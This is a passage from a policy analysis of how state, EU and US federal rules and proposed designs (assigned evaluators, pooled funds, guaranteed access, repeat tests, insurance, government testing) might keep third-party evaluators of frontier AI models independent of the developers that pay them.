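The Attorney General could prove a forbidden shareholding from a share register and a conditional fee from the contract, but would find it much harder to show that the auditor had judged too leniently. To protect its secrets, a developer may reasonably make the auditor work on its premises and forbid it to take notes or keep copies, but this could leave a second auditor with little to recheck. DLA Piper (2026) adds that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report, although the developer must keep a copy for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards.

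Proof of a secret condition would most likely come from an insider. The Act protects employees responsible for managing serious safety risks if they report a violation to the Attorney General. A finance employee who noticed an odd payment would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

The two restrictions apply only to the annual audit. METR and Apollo could test a model before its release on any terms they agreed with the developer, and the developer would only have to summarise the extent of outside evaluators' involvement.

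### California's rules for auditors

California chose to regulate AI auditors without requiring anyone to hire them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills in September 2026, CIO Dive reported. One creates a register of auditors, and the other lets the state recognise some of them as experts in assessing AI risk.

#### The register

*AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) contains the most detailed conflict rules of these laws. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" in California without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. A covered audit checks whether a company has the internal controls it needs to comply with state law, so a test of whether a model can help build a weapon might not count.

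Registered auditors must follow these rules:

- They may not audit a company if they have a financial, business, employment or other tie that would "reasonably be expected to impair" their independence. A reasonable audit fee doesn't count as such a tie by itself.
- They may not audit their own work.
- Nobody may seek, negotiate or accept a job with the company while taking part in its audit.
- They may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the company with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.

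The rule on ties is broad enough to cover most of the benefits in this field, including credits and consulting work. The agency would have to prove only that a reasonable observer would expect the tie to weaken the auditor's independence, not that it had changed a finding. But auditors will judge their own ties first, and they may be lenient. Accenture's business with Anthropic looks like a strong case for a ban, though Accenture could argue that its Claude practice is a small part of a very large company.

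The rule against auditing one's own work, which resembles part of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, would prevent Goodfire from auditing a training process it had materially helped develop for OpenAI.

The agency could enforce the rule on job talks using emails, calendars and the date of an offer. But the legislature made the rule much easier to avoid. Earlier versions of the bill barred an auditor from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit, while the final version lets an auditor contact the company about a job as soon as the audit ends. The change makes it easier for audit firms to recruit people who want to keep their options open, but auditors can still hope for a later job with the company while they are auditing it.

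The final rule on past jobs is also narrower. An economist who left a developer in September could join an audit of its cybersecurity in May, because she had no responsibility for security. If she still owned shares in the developer, the general rule on ties would apply.

Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's standards instead of these rules. Those standards also include independence requirements, but two people auditing the same developer could still face different rules about discussing a job with it if only one of them is a licensed accountant.

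#### What the register won't show

An auditor must give the state its name and contact details, the laws under which it conducts audits, its certificates, its methods and a description of its services. It doesn't have to list its owners, donors, clients or fees, so readers can learn little from the register about whether it depends on Anthropic.

The auditor must give its report to the company it audits, but this law doesn't require either of them to publish it. The report must describe any gaps in the auditor's access. The auditor must also keep the documents behind its results for at least ten years. If the agency receives a complaint, it can use those documents to check whether the evidence supported the report. Auditors under Illinois's restrictions on copying may have difficulty keeping such a complete record.

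The agency can investigate complaints about auditors, remove an auditor from the register, and refer the case to the state's Attorney General or another authority. The auditor first gets notice and a chance to correct the problem or contest the removal. If an accountant in good standing is at fault, the state's accountancy board investigates. Auditors may not punish employees for reporting violations, which could help the agency learn about undocumented deals. But all these duties fall on the auditor, so a developer that offered an auditor a job during an audit wouldn't break this law.

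#### State-approved verifiers

Under the second law, set out in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the same agency has until January 2028 to develop criteria for recognising "independent verification organisations". These organisations may accept payment at "reasonable market rates" from the companies they assess, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the results.

The words "reasonable market rates" matter because without them a developer could openly reward a tester with an extravagant fixed fee. If three firms charge about $400,000 for similar work and a fourth receives $2 million, the agency can ask why. But the agency will struggle to establish a market rate for unusual tests when few organisations do them and their contracts are confidential.

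SB 813 explains independence more fully than the Illinois Act does. A verifier must not depend on the developer for its operations or management, and it must reach its conclusions free from the developer's control. The text doesn't list financial dependence, so a verifier could in principle earn all its income from one developer, although it would have to show that this didn't influence its judgement. The agency may settle this when it writes the criteria.

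Each recognised organisation must report every year to the agency and the legislature on funding changes relevant to its independence. It initially decides which changes are relevant, and it doesn't have to list every gift or credit. The agency must consider conflicts of interest when it decides whether to suspend or end recognition. Evidence of a breach would come mainly from contracts, accounts and the yearly reports.

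Developers do not have to use such an organisation, but earlier versions of the bill gave them a strong reason to. At first, a certificate would have been a defence against lawsuits over harm caused by a model. In a later version, it would have created a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. Under the final law, a court may treat an audit as relevant evidence but not as conclusive.

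This change also reduces the temptation to buy a favourable result. If a certificate would have saved a developer $50 million in expected damages, that amount would have been part of the developer's stake in the finding. At a transfer efficiency of 0.5, the reward needed to keep the verifier honest would have risen by $25 million, which nobody in California was going to pay.

### Laws that only require a description

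New York's RAISE Act and California's earlier Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act are weaker on this subject. Both require large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls this a policy commitment that developers describe for themselves rather than a duty to be audited.

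A developer could write that it invites outside experts when it considers their help useful, without disclosing any fees, access or jobs it gives them. Neither law requires an audit, so a developer would not breach either one by compromising an auditor's independence.

The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that New York, like Illinois, expressly bars private lawsuits over violations. In California, only the Attorney General can seek civil penalties. The evidence of a violation in either state would be the published description, or the lack of one.

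### The European Union

Developers of general-purpose AI can use the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The page for Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* describes the Code as voluntary. Koivula and Tlaie note that the Code sets out when developers need an independent assessment. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reports that companies whose models could pose "systemic risks" should give external evaluators free access to test them.

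Free access can still serve as a reward if the developer decides whom to invite. The Code calls for "appropriate" access without explaining what this means in practice, so the developer also has some choice about how deep the access goes.

The definition of an independent evaluator has needed further work. The EU's AI Office held a workshop on the qualifications and independence of outside evaluators and published its report as the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

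The European Commission also has legal powers to evaluate models itself. In a comment on draft rules for these evaluations, Future of Life Institute (2026) explains that the AI Act refers to access through a model's programming interface and "further appropriate technical means and tools", including source code. Under the more detailed draft rules, the Commission could ask for a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), the systems that run it, and every level of access the developer gives its own employees.

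These powers affect evaluators' access, which the American laws barely address. If the Commission could send in evaluators under its own powers, their access would come from the law, so a developer couldn't withhold it because of a harsh report. A breach would also be easy to prove, because the Commission would have its request and the developer's refusal on file. Some incentive to please developers would remain, because the same evaluators might still want a developer's invitation for their other work.

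### Washington's bill and its promise

The United States has no federal law on the independence of AI evaluators. The FRONTIER Act, which would make the largest developers use licensed verification organisations every six months, is only a bill. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027. DLA Piper mentions another proposal that involves audits, the "Great American AI Act", a bipartisan discussion draft from two members of Congress.

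Illinois lets developers follow a federal law instead of its own Act, but only if the federal law requires independent audits that are substantially equivalent to Illinois's own or stricter. Congress could also override state laws directly.

For now, federal policy rests on the voluntary White House accord, which promises an outside auditor or evaluator. NPR reported that executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed it, and that evaluators still had no uniform rules to protect them from conflicts of interest and the developers' greater power.

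CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that the voluntary accord left unsettled who would pay the evaluators, how much they would see, and whom they would report to. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the problem was, as always, money. A company could appoint a firm that sells its models to other businesses and still claim to have kept its promise. If it appointed nobody, critics could point this out, but no regulator could fine it, because the accord was voluntary.

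### Which rule covers which benefit?

The table compares the four sets of rules that deal most with benefits to testers. The California column combines the two 2026 laws. The table omits the EU because its main contribution concerns access, and New York because it requires only a description.

| Benefit | AEF-1 (voluntary) | Open letter (voluntary) | California (from 2028–29) | Illinois (audits from 2028) |
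|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fees | Bans financial control by the developer | Bans rewards that depend on findings | Allows reasonable fees; bans result-based pay for recognised verifiers | Allows fees; bans result-based pay |
| Shares | Requires disclosure of a competitor's stake in the evaluator | Bans ownership by frontier developers | Bans holdings likely to impair independence | Bans a financial interest, but doesn't define it |
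| Other business | Requires disclosure if it is a relevant conflict | Bans it if significant | Bans it if likely to impair independence | Unclear |
| The next engagement | No specific rule | Calls for funding that survives a harsh report | No specific rule | No rule; the developer hires the auditor each year |
| Access | Can't remove the hope of future access | Calls for access like that of senior staff | Requires the audit report to describe gaps | Guarantees the auditor what it reasonably needs, for the audit only |
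| Jobs | Asks about current jobs; others only if a relevant conflict | Bans a job offered in return for findings | Bans job talks during the audit and some audits of a recent employer | Requires the report to list staff conflicts; no ban on later jobs |
| Grants, credits and joint papers | Requires disclosure if they are a relevant conflict | Bans them if they depend on findings | Bans them if likely to impair independence | Unclear |

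## Which benefits must be neutralised by design?

Some benefits that developers can offer leave no record, and others are necessary for the test, so a regulator can't simply ban them. It has to take them out of the developer's control or give evaluators a stronger reason to report honestly. The table applies the four questions to each channel.

| Benefit | Can the regulator see it? | Can it prove a link to the findings? | Can the test do without it? | Does the deal hold without a court? | Verdict |
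|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay that depends on the result | Yes, in the contract | Yes, from the contract | Yes | Yes, if the developer wants repeat business | Ban |
| Shares in the developer | Yes, if holders must declare them | No proof needed | Yes | No promise needed | Ban |
| Substantial other business | Usually | Rarely | Yes | Yes, through regular orders | Ban |
| Jobs | Yes, once the tester moves | Rarely | Yes, apart from past experience | Yes, if testers see whom developers hire | Ban in part, disclose the rest |
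| Grants and credits | Yes, if both sides must report them | Rarely | Often not | Yes, through renewals | Ban in part, disclose the rest |
| Fixed fees and the next engagement | Yes | Rarely | No, someone must pay and choose | Yes, while the developer chooses | Redesign |
| Access | Yes, with records | Rarely | No | Yes, because it costs little to grant | Redesign |
| Prestige and joint papers | Yes | Rarely | Sometimes | Yes, because it costs nothing | Offset |
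| Unspoken hopes | No | No | No, any skilled tester may have them | There is no deal | Offset |

The regulator should ban the first three benefits because it can make the payment, the shareholding or the sale an offence in itself. The ban on other business has the biggest drawback, since a consultancy like Accenture would probably stop testing before it gave up its Claude practice. The ban still seems worthwhile because the business a developer can offer has almost no upper limit. In the worked example, business with an evaluator's parent company raised the reward needed for honesty from 33 to 81.6.

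The regulator can ban grant and credit contracts that hide the sponsor, and can restrict large gifts of computing power that a tester doesn't need for the test. Publishing the small awards that developers give to thousands of academics is enough.

Future engagements and access must be neutralised by design because the developer can always give an innocent explanation for its choice of tester. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator behind the state's new auditor laws, identified the underlying conflict, which is that evaluators sign contracts with the companies they evaluate. The same redesign also neutralises the fixed fee, which does little harm if the developer can't decide who earns the next one.

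Prestige and unspoken hopes of a job must be neutralised by design. No rule can stop a researcher from enjoying a famous company's praise or wanting to work there, so the regulator can only make honesty more valuable to her.

The classification of jobs is the most open to dispute. The evidence from Moody's suggests that analysts who hoped for a bank job did more accurate work, which is an argument for letting testers take jobs with developers. But analysts and patent examiners also favoured the firms that later hired them, and a tester has very few possible employers, so there is also a case for a full ban. A temporary ban on joining the developer she has just tested seems the best compromise, because she can still try to impress the others. A regulator that found a pattern of favours should make the ban stricter.

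The remaining benefits need structural remedies, which change one or more terms in the condition for an honest report, w + m ≥ kS. Here w is the outside reward for reporting evidence, m is the loss of self-respect the evaluator would suffer by hiding it, k is the transfer efficiency, and S is the developer's stake.

### Let someone else choose the evaluator

If a third party assigns evaluators, a developer can't promise an evaluator the next engagement or threaten to withhold it, so the efficiency k of that channel falls to zero.

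Kalkar and colleagues give the most detailed plan. One body would decide which organisations qualify as evaluators. A separately governed administrator would then assign each job through a committee whose members serve fixed terms and step aside when they have a conflict of interest. Evaluators would bid by submitting a test plan. The committee would check each plan for technical quality, security, expertise and staffing, and compare prices only among those that passed. If several passed, it would rotate the work or hold a competition. The developer could object to an evaluator with a documented conflict of interest or a gap in its qualifications, but couldn't choose a replacement.

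The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors and assign them to audits. Britain's financial regulator already has a similar power. It can require an independent review of a firm by a "skilled person", appoint the reviewer itself and make the firm pay. The British example shows that such appointments are practical, but not whether they produce franker reports. The best evidence on that still comes from Gujarat, where random assignment, central payment and re-checks together cut false reports by about 80%.

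#### Are there enough evaluators?

AI has far fewer testers than Gujarat had auditors. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside assessments of frontier AI safety. They put METR at 21 to 50 staff and Apollo at 15 to 20.

A shortage of qualified testers weakens this remedy less than it seems to. If only one organisation can test for a certain biological risk, the administrator has to assign it every time, so it has no future work to gain or lose by pleasing the developer. The danger is greater with two qualified organisations, because a developer that can get one disqualified has in effect chosen the other. The right to object therefore needs strict limits while there are few qualified testers.

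Frequent rotation would waste what evaluators learn about a developer's systems, so the administrator could assign each evaluator to a developer for, say, three years. The evaluator still wouldn't depend on the developer's goodwill for more work after each test.

#### Who might capture the administrator?

A developer that can't influence the evaluator may try to influence whoever assigns the evaluator. The Federation warns that two Supreme Court decisions, *Loper Bright* and *Slaughter*, will erode the independence of federal agencies and expose them to more partisan pressure. It concludes that private auditors should do the testing under government oversight. But a federal clearinghouse could come under the same pressure, so this plan would partly shift the problem to the clearinghouse.

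Adding another supervisor above the administrator may not help. In a student term paper that extends Tirole's model, Xiong finds that adding a further layer above the person who supervises the supervisor is never worthwhile, though a term paper is weak evidence. A simpler precaution is for the administrator to draw evaluators at random from a published list. An official who wants a lenient evaluator would then have to corrupt the list, which outsiders can inspect.

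### Pay evaluators from a pooled fund

A pooled fund likewise removes the developer's control over fees. Koivula and Tlaie propose an AI Assessment Fund that would select and pay assessors. Each large developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, so the fund would grow with the industry. They calculated in July 2025 that this would be roughly $10 million to $50 million per company, about what a large listed company pays for its financial audit.

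If four companies each paid $30 million, the fund would have $120 million a year. That is modest for the industry, given that Accenture alone expects to invest about $200 million a year in embedded evaluation.

Koivula and Tlaie want an independent nonprofit to run the fund, but suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, could start it. Contributions would apparently be voluntary, like the Federation's opt-in fee. A developer unhappy with its assessor could stop paying, and the fund's managers would know this when they chose the next assessor. Kalkar and colleagues avoid this problem by making payment a legal duty and requiring it in advance.

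#### Where pooled money exists already

Several industries have parts of such a system. American listed companies must pay a fee that supports the PCAOB, which oversees auditors. Drug companies have paid fees towards the government's review of their medicines since 1992. Clothing brands that sign the International Accord on factory safety contribute on a sliding scale. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, takes money from the US government and vehicle makers, and uses separate committees to oversee the research and to review it.

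Meta funds its Oversight Board through a trust. The board hears appeals against Meta's content decisions. Meta put in $130 million for the first six years and can't take the money back, but it still decides how much to add later, so the board depends on Meta's goodwill in the long run.

These examples show that an industry can pay for scrutiny without each company hiring its own inspector, but not how much more honest the inspectors became. The PCAOB's fee also funds only the overseer, and each company still pays its own auditor. Brundage and colleagues found so little evidence on the alternatives that they declined to recommend one, though they thought payment by insurers or regulators deserved particular attention.

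Evaluators who rely on philanthropy also face suspicion. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some evaluators have been attacked for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that counts AI risk among its causes. A compulsory levy would make it harder to accuse evaluators of serving a particular group of donors.

#### Should the fund pay extra for bad news?

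Kalkar and colleagues would forbid both pay for favourable results and extra pay for finding more failures. But the theory of side contracts relies on a reward w for evidence that the evaluator could have hidden.

Their worry about paying per flaw is reasonable, since an evaluator that earned $10,000 for each one would have a reason to report 20 trivial ones. But a flat fee does nothing to counter a hidden reward from the developer. Their plan offers a solution, which is to have reviewers check evaluators' work and let the results influence future assignments. If an assignment brings a profit of 10, and good reviews raise the chance of getting the next one by 30 percentage points, careful and honest work is worth an extra 3. This reward depends on accuracy, so an evaluator can't increase it by padding the list of flaws.

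Kalkar and her three co-authors all belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation. She and Rumman Chowdhury also belong to Humane Intelligence, which could bid for work from such a fund. These ties are no reason to reject the plan, but lawmakers should ask others about the fund's size and who would qualify.

### Make access a legal right

The law could entitle qualified evaluators to a defined level of access. They would get it regardless of what they wrote about the last model, so the developer couldn't use access as a reward.

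In some other industries, companies can't send their inspectors away. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* gives three American examples. Nobody may slaughter animals for human food unless a federal inspector is present. The nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at each power plant, and a banking regulator keeps staff on site at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. These inspectors all work for the government, but a law could give private evaluators similar rights. Jefferson Public Radio reports that California's governor has asked a group of experts whether the state should require developers of the most powerful AI systems to admit embedded evaluators.

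A right to enter isn't enough if the developer decides what the evaluator can see inside. *Embedded Assessments* recommends that the developer give evaluators any further information they ask for unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it must explain to them. If the parties disagree, Kalkar and colleagues would let an arbitrator make a binding decision. Without an arbitrator, a developer could cite security to refuse any awkward request.

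#### The risk of leaks

Developers have good reason to fear wider access. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts to sort the dangers into seven categories:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities by someone who studies its answers
- tampering with the model
- methods of getting round its safeguards
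- accidental exposure of secrets
- stolen passwords or other credentials
- access that continues after the test has ended

These dangers vary with the kind of access. Someone with access to a model's weights might copy them directly, which someone who can only send the model questions can't do. The framework therefore rates each danger for six kinds of access and lists matching precautions, such as giving evaluators only the access they need and ending it on a fixed date. Google supported the project, so one might expect it to take developers' worries seriously, but its purpose is to enable outside testing on a larger scale.

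On-site testing allows stricter precautions. The developer can supply the computers, log what evaluators do and stop them from taking copies home. These limits can leave little to recheck later, so an outside body should hold a secure copy of the evidence.

A legal right will never cover everyone who wants to test a model. Researchers who work without an invitation need a more limited protection, a "safe harbour" that stops developers from closing their accounts or suing them over good-faith research. Adan and colleagues note that the risk of such reprisals has led to calls for this protection. Brundage and colleagues would give it only to researchers who follow established good practice.

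#### The last step of the worked example

In the worked example, the developer has a stake of 100. With fees and jobs banned, it can still offer the tester access worth 10 and prestige worth 3, so the tester needs a reward of 13 to stay honest. If the law guarantees the access, the tester keeps that 10 whatever it reports. The developer can then offer only prestige, and the necessary reward falls to 3.

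The table shows what happens if the rules are less complete. In the third row, the law guarantees basic access but lets the developer grant deeper access worth 4. In the fourth, testers have to wait two years before they can take a job with the developer. By the earlier calculation, this cuts the value of a job from 20 to about 8.

| Rules in force | What the developer can still offer | Reward needed for honesty |
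|---|---|---|
| Ban on fees and jobs | Prestige 3, access 10 | 13 |
| Ban on fees and jobs, full access by right | Prestige 3 | 3 |
| Ban on fees and jobs, basic access by right | Prestige 3, deeper access 4 | 7 |
| Ban on fees, two-year wait for jobs, full access by right | Prestige 3, delayed job 8 | 11 |

The fourth row is closest to this section's verdict, so 11 is a more realistic target than 3. The example doesn't include the next engagement, so all four rows also assume that someone other than the developer assigns the testers.

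Ordinary incentives, such as the better chance of an assignment described above, can provide a reward of 3. A tester with a conscience may not need a reward. If she would count hiding a finding as a loss of 3 or more, m alone satisfies the condition. Rewards this small matter less if the developer's stake grows. A new law might triple the stake to 300, but prestige would still be worth only 3 to the tester.

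### Put a second evaluator on the same model

A second evaluator who looks for the same flaw reduces S, the developer's expected gain from the first evaluator's silence. The developer can still offer prestige, which costs it nothing, but the second evaluator also makes silence risky for the first.

Suppose the second evaluator has a 60% chance of finding the flaw, and the first would lose 5 in reputation if readers learned that it had missed or hidden something so serious. The expected loss is 3, enough to offset the prestige. To offset the package of 11 in the table's last row, the first evaluator would have to lose about 18 in reputation if the flaw were found.

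The regulator doesn't have to repeat every test. If a second team repeats one in five, chosen at random after the first report is in, the chance of exposure falls to 12%. To offset the prestige, exposure would then have to cause the first evaluator a loss of 25, which it probably would for a well-known organisation. Kalkar and colleagues would reserve part of their fund for repeat tests, which neither the developers nor the original evaluator could veto.

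A second test can also catch honest mistakes. *A note on hierarchies and bureaucracies* (2010) points out that when the supervisor in Tirole's model observes nothing, neither he nor the principal can tell which state the agent is in. In Xiong's model, adding a second supervisor alongside the first always saves the principal money. AI testing may not be so simple, because such a model leaves out the shortage of people to do it.

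If six evaluators each cover a different risk, assigning them in pairs to the same risk leaves three risks uncovered. Second tests therefore make most sense where a missed flaw would do the most harm. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks developers to embed several organisations and let them explain publicly where their conclusions differ. This would help readers notice when one evaluator had been unusually lenient, but only if the evaluators' work overlapped.

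### Make insurers bear the loss

An insurer that has to pay for the damage a model causes wants to know about the model's flaws. Suppose it covers $2 billion of possible losses, and a frank report lets it reduce the chance of a full claim by one percentage point. The report saves it $20 million on average, so it can afford to pay the evaluator well for frankness. Insurance therefore raises w, most of all where the insured harm is greatest, whereas a reward from donors isn't tied to the harm in this way.

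AI Frontiers prefers compulsory insurance to licensed testers chosen by developers. Insurance is appealing because a lenient insurer might win customers with low premiums, but it would also have to pay when their models failed.

Insurance has worked this way before. Koivula and Tlaie trace Germany's TÜV inspection bodies to a boiler explosion at a brewery in 1865, after which more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. Its successors now check products from cars to medical devices. But a boiler explosion harms one site, and in a country with many boilers, it soon becomes clear how often they fail.

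An AI disaster could harm many countries at once, and insurers would have almost no record to learn from. Suppose a model could cause $50 billion of damage. The average annual loss is $5 million if the chance of disaster is one in 10,000 a year, and $50 million if it is one in 1,000. An insurer couldn't tell which estimate was right from ten years without a disaster, because the chance of such a decade is about 99.9% at the lower risk and 99% at the higher. An insurer with $5 billion of capital would also go bankrupt after paying the first $5 billion, so it has little reason to care about the other $45 billion.

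Insurance is therefore better suited to frequent, moderate losses, such as faulty code or bad medical advice. Koivula and Tlaie add that it needs clear laws on who is liable. Some insurers have asked governments about exclusions for AI risks, and Brundage and colleagues want a quick answer either way.

### Let the government test

A government can pay testers itself, so that the developer no longer pays them or chooses who tests the next model. It can also reward testers for evidence of serious danger, though most governments would find it easier to promote them than to pay them bounties.

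Britain has gone furthest in building government capacity to test AI models. According to Brundage and colleagues, UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, which makes it larger than METR and Apollo combined. Hurel and colleagues record that it assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. The common objection that governments can't attract experts is therefore weaker in Britain than in the United States, where CAISI has substantially fewer resources.

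Political pressure is a more serious objection. In 2025, the US government refocused CAISI on national security, including threats from adversaries' AI systems. That may have been sensible, but it shows how quickly a government can change what its testers look for. A government that wants its country's companies to win an international race might also prefer not to hear that their models are unsafe. Government testers and private evaluators with guaranteed access could act as a check on each other.

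Government staff can also grow close to the company they inspect, or hope to work there. *Embedded Assessments* notes that, for this reason, nuclear and banking supervisors have rules on rotating staff or on the jobs they take later. It also suggests that colleagues who work outside the developer should periodically review the findings, which would help private evaluators too.

### Give testers secure pay and careers

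Better pay at the evaluator reduces the value of a job at the developer. In an earlier example, a researcher earned $400,000 a year from an evaluator and could have earned $700,000 from a developer. Over four years, a five-point increase in her chance of getting the job was worth $60,000 to her. If the evaluator paid her $600,000, the same increase would be worth only $20,000, so k would fall by two-thirds for a developer offering the same job.

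Raising the pay of 35 testers by $200,000 each would cost $7 million a year. A small nonprofit would struggle to find the money, but a levy on developers could cover it easily. Higher pay would also ease the shortage of evaluators, because more of them could afford to stay.

The security of evaluators' pay matters as well as the amount. Meta's Oversight Board is one model. A trust holds the members' contracts, and Meta can't end them. Separate trustees, who serve fixed terms, must agree before a member's contract ends. Evaluators could have similar contracts with the pooled fund, so that no single report would put their income at risk.

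Complete security could make testers careless, since they would get the same salary whether or not they searched thoroughly. A fund should therefore protect them from punishment for unwelcome conclusions but let reviewers penalise poor work. Reviewers would have to judge the evidence and the method, regardless of whether the developer liked the result.

### Give evaluators more power

An evaluator with more freedom to act on what it learns can be harder to bribe. Felli and Hortala-Vallve (2011) reach this conclusion in *Preventing Collusion through Discretion*, using a model in which the supervisor knows less about the agent than the agent does.

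A developer and an evaluator have to talk to arrange a secret deal, and the developer's interest in one may reveal something. If a developer's manager hints that a mild report would bring more access, the evaluator learns that there is probably something worth hiding. An evaluator with no power can do little with this knowledge, but the hint is dangerous for the developer if the evaluator can extend the test, demand the relevant logs or take the information to a regulator.

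The regulator strengthens this threat by paying an evaluator who breaks a secret deal. Suppose the developer offers a benefit worth 10, and an evaluator who broke the deal would lose that benefit and another 4 in damaged relations. If the regulator pays 15 for proof of the offer, the evaluator gets 11 by accepting the deal and then reporting it, compared with 10 by keeping it. The developer can work this out, so it never makes the offer, and the promised payment adds to w without the regulator ever having to pay it.

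This result requires that the supervisor can break the deal, that the agent knows something she doesn't, and that employees can quit after signing their contracts. If they can't quit, preventing the deal still costs less than usual but is no longer free. Felli and Hortala-Vallve acknowledge that Celik studied a similar organisation and found that delegating power to the supervisor isn't necessarily the best policy. They recommend only limited discretion, because a supervisor who dislikes risk shouldn't have to bear all the consequences of the agent's work.

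They support their argument with older observations of workplaces, where staff spoke freely to supervisors who had no power over them and feared the managers who did. Nobody appears to have tested the idea on AI evaluators. The idea also can't deter a deal that nobody discusses, so it wouldn't address a tester's private hope of a job.

More power could create a new problem, because an evaluator that could block a release might ask for large favours in return for its approval. Kalkar and colleagues would avoid this by treating findings as evidence for regulators and courts, who would decide what happened to the model. The two positions are compatible if evaluators get more power over the investigation and none over the release. An evaluator could then extend its search by a week if a manager's hint made it suspicious, but it could not trade approval for favours.
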